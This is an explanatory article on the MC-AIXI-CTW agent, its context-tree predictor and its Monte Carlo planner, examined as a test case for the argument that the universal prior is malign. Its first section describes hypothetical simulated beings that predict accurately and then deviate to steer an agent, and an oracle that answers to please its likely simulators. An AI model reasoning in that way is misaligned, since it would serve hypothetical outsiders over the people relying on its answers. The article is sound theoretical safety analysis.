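# MC-AIXI-CTW and the safety of approximate universal agents

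## Universal agents and the worry about simulators

MC-AIXI-CTW is a program that learns by trial and error how to act in an environment it initially knows nothing about. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI predicts and plans with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, and no computer can run it. MC-AIXI-CTW has the same overall design but mixes over a far smaller set of models, called context trees, which predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits.

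MC-AIXI-CTW is relevant to AI safety because of an argument about AIXI, the ideal behind it. Some computable environments contain intelligent beings, and several researchers have argued that these beings could influence the predictions, and therefore the decisions, of anyone who uses the full mixture. A hypothesis that describes such an environment is a simulator hypothesis, and it is malign when the beings' influence does harm. MC-AIXI-CTW is a useful test case because it is a working relative of AIXI with a set of models small enough to examine directly.

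### Agents, environments and mixtures

The theory describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle $t$ the agent performs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $x_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. An environment $\rho$ is a rule that assigns a probability $\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$ to every string of $n$ percepts, given the agent's first $n$ actions. An action cannot change the probability of earlier percepts. Otherwise the next percept can depend on the entire history in any way, so the definition covers both card games against an opponent and mazes with hidden walls. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of future cycles.

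An agent that does not know its environment can spread its bets. It starts with a model class $\mathcal{M}$, a countable set of candidate environments, and gives each candidate a positive prior weight $w_0^\rho$, with all the weights adding up to one. It then predicts with the weighted average

$$\xi=w_0^{\rho_1}\rho_1+w_0^{\rho_2}\rho_2+w_0^{\rho_3}\rho_3+\cdots,$$

which is a Bayesian mixture of the members $\rho_1,\rho_2,\rho_3,\ldots$ of the class. Let $\rho(h_n)$ stand for the probability that $\rho$ gives to the first $n$ percepts, given the agent's actions. After $n$ cycles each candidate has the posterior weight

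$$w_n^{\rho}=w_0^{\rho}\cdot\frac{\rho(h_n)}{\xi(h_n)},$$

so candidates gain weight when they gave high probability to what actually happened. Suppose the class holds only two accounts of a lever: either it always pays out, or it pays out half the time. With equal prior weights, three payouts in a row raise the "always" account to 8/9, and the mixture predicts a fourth payout with probability 17/18. One failure would reduce the "always" account to zero for good.

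Veness and colleagues adapt a proof of Hutter's to show why a rich model class is attractive. If the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, the expected squared differences between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities sum to at most $-\ln w_0^{\mu}$ over all cycles. When $\mu$ is not in the class, the mixture can still predict well if some member of the class stays close to $\mu$.

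### AIXI

AIXI pushes this reasoning to its limit and uses the largest class that a Turing machine can express. It chooses its action at time $t$ by the formula

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\left[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\right]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})=o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The last sum runs over every program that, given the actions, outputs exactly the listed percepts, which are the real ones up to time $t-1$ followed by one imagined future. Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The square bracket holds the total reward along the imagined future.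 Further left, the sums over $o$ and $r$ average over the observations and rewards the environment may return, and each "max" selects the best action at that point, given what the agent would have seen by then. The number $m$ sets how far ahead the agent looks, and "arg max" returns the current action with the highest expected total reward.

The programs in this formula are deterministic, but an equivalent version replaces the last sum with a mixture that gives each environment $\rho$ the weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$. $K(\rho)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\rho$, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. These weights are the universal prior. AIXI is therefore a Bayesian mixture agent whose class includes every computable environment, and its bound on total prediction error becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

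*From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper limit of a formal measure of machine intelligence, and says the main difficulty is that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. The formula puts no limit on how long a program may run, and no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually print the required output.

### Why the universal prior might be malign

The worry about simulators starts from that missing time limit. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, worked it out at greater length. Both discuss Solomonoff induction, which uses the universal prior to predict a string of bits. AIXI extends the same scheme to an agent that acts, so a fault in the prior would carry over. The argument needs four premises:

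1. The class contains programs that host reasoning beings.
2. Some of these programs are short enough to compete with the true model.
3. The beings can find out which data someone is predicting, and can predict those data well.
4. The beings can deviate from accurate prediction at a moment of their choosing.

One reason to think such programs exist is that a short program can specify a rich world. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. If a world with fixed laws like these runs for long enough, evolution may produce beings with goals, who would then gradually gain control of more of their world. Running the program that long would take immense computation, but the universal prior penalises only the program's length.

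Xu estimates the length at about 4 bytes for the rule of the game in a favourable programming language, 8 bytes for the starting pattern and 2 bytes for the instruction to read output from some cell. Allowing for error, Xu proposes a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody has exhibited a pattern of that size that leads to intelligent life. The true model is not short either, because it has to specify the physics of our universe and then pick out one sensor, on one planet, at one time.

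Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes Wei Dai's comparison of the true model with the simulator hypothesis. Let Predictoria be the civilisation that uses the prior and Adversaria the one that hopes to influence it, and suppose for simplicity that both live under the same laws of physics $P$. Specifying the true model takes $K(P)$ bits, plus the bits for Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. Specifying the simulator hypothesis takes $K(P)$ bits, plus the bits for Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to one of its simulations. The $K(P)$ term is the same in both, so it cancels. Adversaria's technology and motives add no bits, because they arise when the program runs. Adversaria could also run a trillion simulations, each with its own weight.

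The beings would have to find the right data by reasoning from inside their own universe. Xu imagines them discovering that their physics has a short description, concluding that their behaviour forms part of the universal prior, and working out the simplest places from which a program might read its output. They would then simulate other universes to look for important decisions that depend on the prior, and could ignore most of what they found. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a prior that favours the beings, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would multiply the beings' influence there by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, equivalent to about 30 to 40 bits of program length. The part of this gain that comes from selecting universes is called the "anthropic update".

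The freedom to choose the moment of deviation looks as if it should cost something. A program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then changes course is, on the face of it, longer than one that never changes. Xu replies that the change is nowhere in the program. The beings decide on it themselves, and the text of the program is the same whether they do or not. Nor does Bayesian updating expose them beforehand. For a simulator hypothesis $\sigma$ and the true model $\mu$,

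$$\frac{w_n^{\sigma}}{w_n^{\mu}}=\frac{w_0^{\sigma}}{w_0^{\mu}}\cdot\frac{\sigma(h_n)}{\mu(h_n)},$$

and as long as both give the same probabilities to the data, the last factor equals one and the prior ratio stands. The simulator hypothesis loses weight only after it has mispredicted, by which time the agent may have made its decision.

AIXI's error bound does not exclude this, because it limits the total error, not when the errors occur. If the true model is a million bits long, the bound is about 693,000. A single prediction can add at most 2 to the total, so the bound allows more than 300,000 completely wrong predictions.

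### The dispute

Many of the doubts concern what the beings could know. A program cannot read back its own output, so nothing inside the simulated world shows where the output comes from, and the beings would be guessing without feedback. Xu reports that Christiano answers a related objection by arguing that a program that models the real sensor also needs an awkward rule for extracting the right bits, so the awkwardness does not count against simulators in particular. Another difficulty is that beings in a computable world cannot run the universal prior, or simulate anyone who does. They can only study computable substitutes, and a substitute that people found practical would probably favour fast programs over slow ones like the beings' own universe. Defenders of the argument reply that influencing a process takes less knowledge than reproducing it.

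Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the worry about simulators does not depend on the universal prior. In the paper's example, a government asks an honest oracle whether its president will look back with approval on a war. The oracle reasons that simulations of such a moment are easy to run and probably outnumber the real one, so it gives the answer that the likely simulators would reward. Matolcsi mostly blames the question, because the government asked for probabilities when it needed expected values that weight each situation by how much depends on it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar failure, called "anthropic capture", in predictive models that treat their training data as coming from a simulation.

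Wyeth, previously a sceptic, now gives the argument some credence. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its prior does not favour data from a decision-maker's sensors over data from, say, the interior of a star, so specifying the sensors as the source takes extra bits. Adversaria would simulate only decision-makers, so hypotheses in which it produces the data avoid much of this extra length. Wyeth nonetheless thinks that the prior is probably not malign "in practice", because Adversaria would have to be simple, evolve intelligence fairly early, have enormous computing power and care a great deal about other universes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) has since extended AIXI to agents that model themselves as part of the universe, though its subject is how such agents predict and cooperate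 with one another.

All the weights in this dispute also depend on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine $U$ used to define program length. Switching machines changes the lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a poor choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. An estimate such as Xu's 10 to 1,000 bytes therefore has no meaning without a specified machine, and Xu explicitly lets the beings look for users whose machine suits them.

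The dependence goes further for AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any computable policy $\pi$ and construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The combination $\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$ is still a universal mixture. An agent that follows $\pi$ never sees evidence against $\nu$, so the normalised weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI with this mixture therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects an average reward above $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The construction involves no reasoning beings, and it shows that a hypothesis can determine an agent's actions through a prediction the agent never tests.

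### A computable replacement

Nobody can build AIXI, and Wyeth points out that any real robot would use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply. Any computable replacement for the universal mixture fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor of bits, we can construct a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg concludes that designers should think hard about which restrictive assumptions they build in. Defenders of the universal prior often answer the worry about reference machines by saying that different priors converge as data accumulate,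 but Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that computable approximations do not always converge.

Computability alone does not obviously remove the simulators. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one participant proposes a mixture over all programs up to a fixed length and running time. Another objects that a time limit would probably exclude our universe as a hypothesis, and that the search might instead find a program that is a capable learner, possibly with goals. If the limits are generous enough, such a class can still include programs that reason.

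MC-AIXI-CTW restricts its model class much more severely, to context trees. BoMAI, a theoretical agent, instead relies on a proof that, under stated assumptions, it will lose any incentive to affect the outside world. The question for MC-AIXI-CTW is whether dropping the universal mixture also removes the worry about simulators, and how much of AIXI's ability to learn is lost as a result.

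## How MC-AIXI-CTW learns and plans

AIXI has two parts, a mixture that predicts percepts and a search for the most rewarding actions. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces each with a procedure that a computer can run. It predicts percepts with context tree weighting, a data compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens introduced in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (1995). Its planner, ρUCT, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search that estimates how good an action is by simulating many possible futures.

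### Percepts as bits

Context tree weighting predicts one bit at a time, so every action, observation and reward must be encoded as a fixed-length string of bits. In the cheese maze, one of the test problems, a simulated mouse moves up, down, left or right (2 bits) and senses which of the four neighbouring cells are walls (4 bits). It receives 10 for finding the cheese, −10 for hitting a wall and −1 for any other move. Adding 10 to each reward removes the negative numbers, and the results fit into 5 bits. One cycle therefore takes 11 bits. The agent chooses the 2 action bits and predicts the other 9, learning to predict rewards in the same way as observations.

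### A single context tree

A context tree, technically called a prediction suffix tree, uses the most recent bits to predict the next one. Those bits, taken in reverse order, determine a path to a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is a 1. Veness and colleagues give an example with three leaves. If the last bit was a 1, the probability is 0.1. If the last bit was a 0 and the one before it a 1, the probability is 0.3, and if both were 0 it is 0.5. After the string 1110, the probability of a 1 is 0.3, and the two oldest bits make no difference. A tree can use many recent bits in some situations and only one in others, so it may need far fewer probabilities than a table of every possible recent string.

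The agent has to learn the probabilities at the leaves. Each leaf counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context and applies the KT estimator, which Krichevsky and Trofimov introduced in 1981. With $a$ zeros and $b$ ones so far, it predicts

$$\Pr(\text{next bit}=1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

At a new leaf, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 starts at 1/2. It rises to 3/4 after a single 1, and after nine ones and one zero it is about 0.86. The estimate never reaches 0 or 1, so the learner never treats any future as impossible.

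Multiplying the successive predictions gives the KT probability of a whole sequence, which depends only on the counts. For one 0 and one 1, in either order, it is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Averaging over every possible fixed probability $\theta$, with a prior density proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, gives the same result. Each leaf is therefore itself a Bayesian mixture over a continuous range of values. Willems and colleagues show that the loss from not knowing $\theta$, compared with using the best fixed probability, is at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits after $n$ observations, or about 6 bits after 1,000.

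### Averaging over all trees

The right shape of tree is also unknown, so the agent gives prior weight to every tree of depth at most $D$. The weight comes from a code that describes the tree's shape, starting at the root and taking the branch for a 1 before the branch for a 0. The code has a 1 for each node that splits and a 0 for each leaf, except that leaves at depth $D$ need no symbol because they cannot split. The code for tree $M$ has length $\Gamma_D(M)$, and the tree's prior weight is $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$.

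With $D=3$, the three-leaf example has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. With $D=2$, its two deepest leaves need no symbol, so the code shrinks to 101 and the weight rises to 1/8. Each tree's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin at every node above the maximum depth to decide whether to split, so the weights of all trees add up to one. Small trees get more weight, much as short programs do in AIXI's prior.

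There are too many trees to add up one by one. Each tree is either a single leaf or a root with two smaller trees below it, so the number of trees for depth $D$ is the square of the number for depth $D-1$, plus one. There are 5 trees for depth 2 and 458,330 for depth 5. For depth 96, which several of the experiments use, there are more than $2^{2^{95}}$.

Willems and colleagues avoid the enumeration by keeping one full tree of counts. Every node in it, not just every leaf, records the bits that have followed its context. Let $\mathrm{KT}_n$ be the KT probability of the bits recorded at node $n$. At depth $D$ the weighted probability $P_w^n$ is simply $\mathrm{KT}_n$. At every other node it is

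$$P_w^n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1},$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the node's two children. The first term covers all trees that stop at this node, and the second covers all trees that split there. A tree that splits can combine any subtree on one side with any subtree on the other. By the distributive law, the sum over all such pairs equals the product of the two separate sums. Applying this from the bottom to the top makes the value at the root exactly equal to the weighted sum over all trees.

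Each new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to depth $D$. The agent updates the $D+1$ nodes on that path and reuses the stored values of the others. The work per bit therefore grows linearly with $D$, whereas listing the trees would take time of order $2^{2^D}$.

Veness and colleagues illustrate the counting with $D=2$ and the history 1001. The first two bits, 10, serve only as the initial context. The third bit is a 0 and arrives after 10. The fourth is a 1 and arrives after 00. The recursion then gives these values:

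| Context | Bits recorded | KT probability | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| last two bits were 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| last two bits were 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| last bit was 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ × 1/8 + ½ × (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/16 |
| last bit was 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| any (the root) | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ × 1/8 + ½ × (3/16 × 1) = 5/32 |

The mixture assigns the two bits a probability of 5/32, or 0.15625. Summing over the five trees directly gives the same value. The single-leaf tree has weight 1/2 and gives the data probability 1/8. The other four trees have weight 1/8 each. Two of them stop at a final 0 and give the data probability 1/8, while the other two also use the bit before it and give the data probability 1/4.

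The weights also shift as the agent learns. The two trees that look past a final 0 started with a quarter of the total weight and have 40 per cent after two bits. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, the agent computes what the root value would become if it were a 1 and divides that by the current value. Here the result is 5/64 divided by 5/32, or 1/2, because the new bit follows a 1 and the agent has not yet seen what comes after a 1.

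Willems and colleagues prove a performance guarantee that needs no assumption about where the data come from. Take any tree $M$ of depth at most $D$, with the best possible fixed probabilities at its leaves. On any sequence of $T$ bits, the mixture loses at most

$$\Gamma_D(M)+|L(M)|\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{T}{|L(M)|}\right)$$

bits compared with that tree, where $|L(M)|$ is its number of leaves, $\gamma(z)=z$ for $z<1$ and $\gamma(z)=\tfrac12\log_2 z+1$ otherwise. (Compression costs up to two bits more, which do not matter for prediction.) The mixture therefore competes with the best tree even on data that no tree describes well. In that case, of course, the best tree may itself predict badly.

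### Actions and separate trees for each bit

Compression involves no actions, so Veness and colleagues had to adapt context tree weighting. When the agent acts, it appends the bits of the action to the history but leaves all the counts unchanged. Later predictions can depend on the action, but the model never predicts the agent's actions. This makes the model an environment in the sense AIXI requires.

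*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter paper, used one tree for all the bits of a percept. The same recent bits can occur in the middle of an observation and at the start of a reward, so they may not be enough to determine which kind of bit comes next. The full version of the agent therefore keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept, nine in the cheese maze. The tree for bit $i$ predicts from the last $D$ bits before the percept, including the current action, plus the $i-1$ bits of the percept that have already arrived. The prior weight of a combination of trees is the product of their individual weights, so the agent can run the recursion for each tree separately and multiply the results.

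The context depth limits how far back the agent can look. In the cheese maze, a depth of 96 bits covers the current action and eight complete earlier cycles. In the Pacman test, where a cycle takes 26 bits, the same depth covers only three earlier cycles.

Replacing the universal mixture with this one keeps the form of AIXI's formula for the best action, but the sum is now over trees with weights $2^{-\Gamma}$ instead of programs. The agent predicts with all the trees together, whereas BLHT, an earlier algorithm that also used such trees, predicted with only the most probable one. Veness and colleagues say that the mixture allows a much stronger convergence result.

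### Planning with ρUCT

Even with an efficient predictor, calculating AIXI's best action exactly is infeasible, because the calculation considers every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. In the Pacman test, a cycle has up to $2^{26}$ combinations of action and percept, so looking ahead four cycles gives about $2\times10^{31}$ sequences. ρUCT samples from these sequences instead of considering them all. It adapts UCT, a 2006 algorithm by Kocsis and Szepesvári, to agents whose predictions depend on their whole history.

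ρUCT builds a search tree, which is a different object from the context trees. Its nodes are possible future histories, and each node stores the average reward of the simulations that passed through it and a count of those simulations. One simulation has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the present, the planner picks actions by a formula that favours promising and rarely tried ones. After each action it draws a percept, bit by bit, from the context-tree mixture.
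2. **Expansion.** When the simulation reaches a history that the search tree does not yet contain, the planner adds a node for it.
3. **Rollout.** From the new node onwards the planner chooses actions uniformly at random, still drawing percepts from the mixture, until it reaches the horizon $m$.
4. **Backup.** Every node on the path updates its average with the reward that the simulation collected after it.

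The selection formula is the upper confidence bound, a rule from the study of slot machines with unknown payouts. At history $h$ the planner picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

$\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward so far after taking $a$, and $m$ is the number of cycles left. Dividing by $m(\beta-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards, puts all actions on a common scale. $T(h)$ and $T(ha)$ are the numbers of visits to the history and to the action. Suppose one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 tries and a second has 0.4 after 10. With $C=1$, their scores are about 0.83 and 1.08, so the planner tries the second action. With $C=0.2$, the scores are about 0.65 and 0.54, so it chooses the first. The planner always tries untried actions before any others.

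During a simulation, the context trees update on each imagined percept as if it were real, and the program reverses the updates afterwards. This lets the planner take into account the information an action will bring. In Tiger, another test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the wrong one gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after one listen has an expected reward of −6.5. After two listens that agree, the chance of being right is about 97 per cent and the expected reward is about 6.7. A planner that ignored what it would learn from listening would have no reason to listen.

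Veness and colleagues state that as the number of simulations grows, ρUCT's estimates converge to the exact values under the model and the chance of choosing a worse action goes to zero. They rely on a 2006 proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that this proof is incomplete because it assumes that large deviations from the average become exponentially unlikely. Other researchers had shown that this assumption fails even for simple slot machines. Shah and colleagues replaced the logarithmic bonus in the formula with one proportional to $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$, for $t$ visits to the node and $s$ tries of the action, and proved that this version converges. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), their result covers problems with deterministic dynamics, and later work extended it to problems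 with random dynamics.

The gap matters more for the speed of convergence than for convergence itself, which a simpler argument establishes when there are finitely many actions and percepts and the horizon is fixed. The logarithm in the bonus grows without bound, so the planner tries every action infinitely often, and the averages at the bottom of the search tree settle on their true values. Once they have settled, the planner chooses a worse action only a logarithmic number of times, so the average one level up approaches the value of the best action. The same argument applies at each level up to the root.

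This argument gives no useful estimate of how many simulations are enough. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls the known rate for the corrected algorithm "dispiriting". The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. Chang adds that in the worst case the computation required also depends on the number of states. In ρUCT the states are histories, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon.

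The practical agent departs from AIXI in two further ways. Instead of planning to the end of its life, as it should in theory, it looks a fixed number of cycles ahead, between 2 and 12 in the experiments, and moves this window forward after every action. It also takes random actions while it learns, because the benefit of exploring often lies beyond this short horizon. At time $t$ it acts at random with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$. With the Tiger settings, $\varepsilon=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9999$, almost every early action is random, but the probability falls to about 36 per cent after 10,000 cycles and under 1 per cent after 50,000.

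### What the theorems guarantee

The main guarantees from Veness and colleagues apply to stationary $n$-Markov environments, in which a fixed rule relates the next percept to only the current action and the last $n$ cycles. A set of context trees with fixed probabilities at the leaves can represent any such environment exactly if the context is deep enough.

Strictly speaking, the agent's model class contains none of these environments, because its leaves keep adjusting their estimates. The general error bound for mixtures still helps, because each of them has a close match in the class. Let $M_1,\ldots,M_k$ be the trees that describe the environment, one for each percept bit, and let $D_j$ be the maximum depth for tree $j$. The expected squared prediction errors over $n$ cycles then add up to at most

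$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Gamma_{D_j}(M_j)\ln 2+\sum_{j=1}^{k}|L(M_j)|\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{n}{|L(M_j)|}\right).$$

The first sum accounts for the error made while finding the right trees, and it does not grow with time. The second accounts for the error made while learning the probabilities at the leaves, and it eventually grows only like $\log n$. The average error per cycle therefore falls towards zero at the rate $\log n/n$.

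The constants can be enormous. A complete tree of depth 20 has more than a million leaves, so for the first million cycles the second sum for that tree is $n$. Since the squared error in a cycle can never exceed 2, the bound places almost no constraint on the agent's early prediction errors.

A second theorem turns accurate prediction into accurate valuation. For a fixed policy, a lookahead of at most $H$ cycles and a maximum reward $r_{\max}$, the squared differences between the policy's value under the learned model and its true value add up, over a lifetime of $b$ cycles, to at most

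$$2H^3r_{\max}^2\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Gamma_{D_j}(M_j)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}|L(M_j)|\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{b}{|L(M_j)|}\right)\right].$$

For a fixed $H$ this also grows only logarithmically, so the average error goes to zero. The guarantee is weaker for longer lookaheads because of the factor $H^3$, and it does not extend to the whole future at once. It also applies only to histories that the policy itself produces, so an agent that never opens the left door may have a poor idea of what would happen if it did.

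Neither theorem shows that the agent acts well. Veness and colleagues address this using self-optimising policies, whose average reward approaches the best achievable as the agent's lifetime grows, whichever environment in the class is the true one. They prove that a Bayesian mixture agent has this property if its class is a countable set of stationary, ergodic $n$-Markov environments. An environment is ergodic if, under some policy, every possible stretch of $n$ cycles keeps recurring, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

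MC-AIXI-CTW does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Each KT estimator averages over a continuum of probabilities, so the model class is uncountable, and Veness and colleagues admit that their argument "isn't completely rigorous". They suggest replacing each estimator with a mixture over a fine grid of fixed probabilities, which would make the class countable and behave almost identically. Even then, the theorem applies to an agent that plans exactly and to the end of its life, whereas the program they ran plans by random sampling and looks at most 12 cycles ahead.

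### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and on a version of the video game Pacman. Apart from the cheese maze and Tiger, the small problems were a four-cell maze and a 4 × 4 grid, in both of which every cell looks the same, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, a simplified poker game, and an extended Tiger. The agent started each problem without knowing the rules. At various points in training, the researchers switched off random exploration and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles.

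"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" compares MC-AIXI-CTW with two other general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree also sorts histories with a tree, but it grows a single tree using statistical tests, while MC-AIXI-CTW averages over all trees up to a fixed depth. Active-LZ predicts with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression and is proven to eventually act optimally in $n$-Markov environments. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat each algorithm on every problem that algorithm could run on. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not run on tic-tac-toe, because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its tests were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take up to two days.

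The comparison with U-Tree is somewhat less certain because no reference program was publicly available. The researchers had to write their own, though they tuned it separately for each problem. For Active-LZ, they checked that their version reproduced the published results.

The next table lists the experience and search that the agent needed for near-optimal play on a workstation of the time. Its last two columns compare ρUCT with one-step rollouts, a simpler planner that tries each immediate action and follows it with random ones, without building a search tree.

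| Problem | Context depth $D$ | Horizon | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward, ρUCT | Average reward, one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
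| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Simplified poker | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The poker game, Kuhn poker, uses three cards but still rewards bluffing. Against an opponent who plays a game-theoretically optimal strategy, the agent can win at most 1/18 per round on average. The agent came close to that average after 5 million cycles. According to the shorter paper by Veness and colleagues, its main difficulty in tic-tac-toe was learning not to make illegal moves, which lose the game immediately.

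On most of the problems, the simpler planner did about as well as ρUCT. The authors attribute this to their "modest set of test domains", in which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. Extended Tiger is the clear exception. To get the gold, which is worth 30, the agent has to listen while seated, stand up, and then open the right door. The simpler planner evaluates "stand" with rollouts that continue with random actions, which often open the wrong door, so standing up looks like a mistake. Its average reward of −0.97 per cycle is close to the −1 an agent would get by listening forever. ρUCT finds in its search tree that standing up is worthwhile if the agent then opens the right door, and it averages 3.97.

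The theorems don't cover all of this success. Tiger is not $n$-Markov for any $n$, because an agent could keep listening indefinitely, and everything it heard would be evidence of where the tiger is. But a near-optimal agent opens a door after a few listens, so the relevant evidence normally fits into the eight cycles that the agent can see.

Pacman was a much harder test. The game has about $10^{60}$ underlying states, and the agent sees only 16 bits of information about nearby walls, food and ghosts. Nobody knows the best possible score. The agent kept improving with more experience and more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. Its behaviour sometimes became erratic in long corridors with nothing in sight.

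These tests measured average reward, not safety. None of the problems included an action that could interfere with the reward signal or affect anyone outside the game.

Veness and colleagues name two main limitations, the model class and exploration. The agent will do badly if no context tree of limited depth predicts its environment well, and if the right tree is large, it will need a prohibitive amount of experience. They consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, and propose several ways to enlarge the class. A Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power would calculate when exploring is worthwhile, but that calculation is intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically short. MC-AIXI-CTW explores by taking random actions instead, and Veness and colleagues expect that harder problems may need a better method.

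## The case that context trees leave no room for simulators

Veness and colleagues count their restricted model class as a limitation, but it is also the basis of a safety argument. The worry about simulators applies only if some programs host reasoning beings, those programs have enough prior weight, and the beings can predict the agent's data and deviate at a moment they choose. Veness and colleagues wrote six years before Christiano's blog post and did not consider these premises, but they defined the class precisely enough to test each premise against it.

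### Nothing for a simulated being to run on

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu uses an invented programming language called python^10 to explain how simulators get into the universal prior. Programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quoted text. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to put it in quotation marks and run it as ordinary Python with the command "exec", so that only four letters have to be typed ten times. A simulator hypothesis takes a similar shortcut, in which a short program sets up a world and the inhabitants of that world do the predicting.

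Context trees cannot execute data as code. A tree only selects a leaf, using at most the $D$ most recent bits. It has no loops or stored variables, and it does no computation between percepts. If the probabilities at the leaves are fixed, the same $D$ bits lead to the same prediction in every cycle.

The trees that the agent actually uses also have memory in the counts at their leaves, which can go back to the start of the agent's life. But each leaf stores only two numbers. They do not preserve the order in which the bits arrived, and the KT estimator turns them into a probability by one fixed formula. A new bit's only effect on a leaf is to make the same bit more likely there next time, so a leaf's two counts cannot contain a world with inhabitants.

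*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* makes a closely related argument about neural networks, reporting a remark by Christiano that networks without weight sharing are "probably benign". A network shares weights if it applies the same learned numbers in many places, as convolutional networks do. A large enough convolutional network could simulate the Game of Life, so the worry about simulators applies to it too. Without sharing, every step of a computation needs its own parameters, so a long simulation needs a very long description. The remark is informal and unproven. The case is easier to make for context trees, which share nothing between leaves and do no calculation beyond selecting one.

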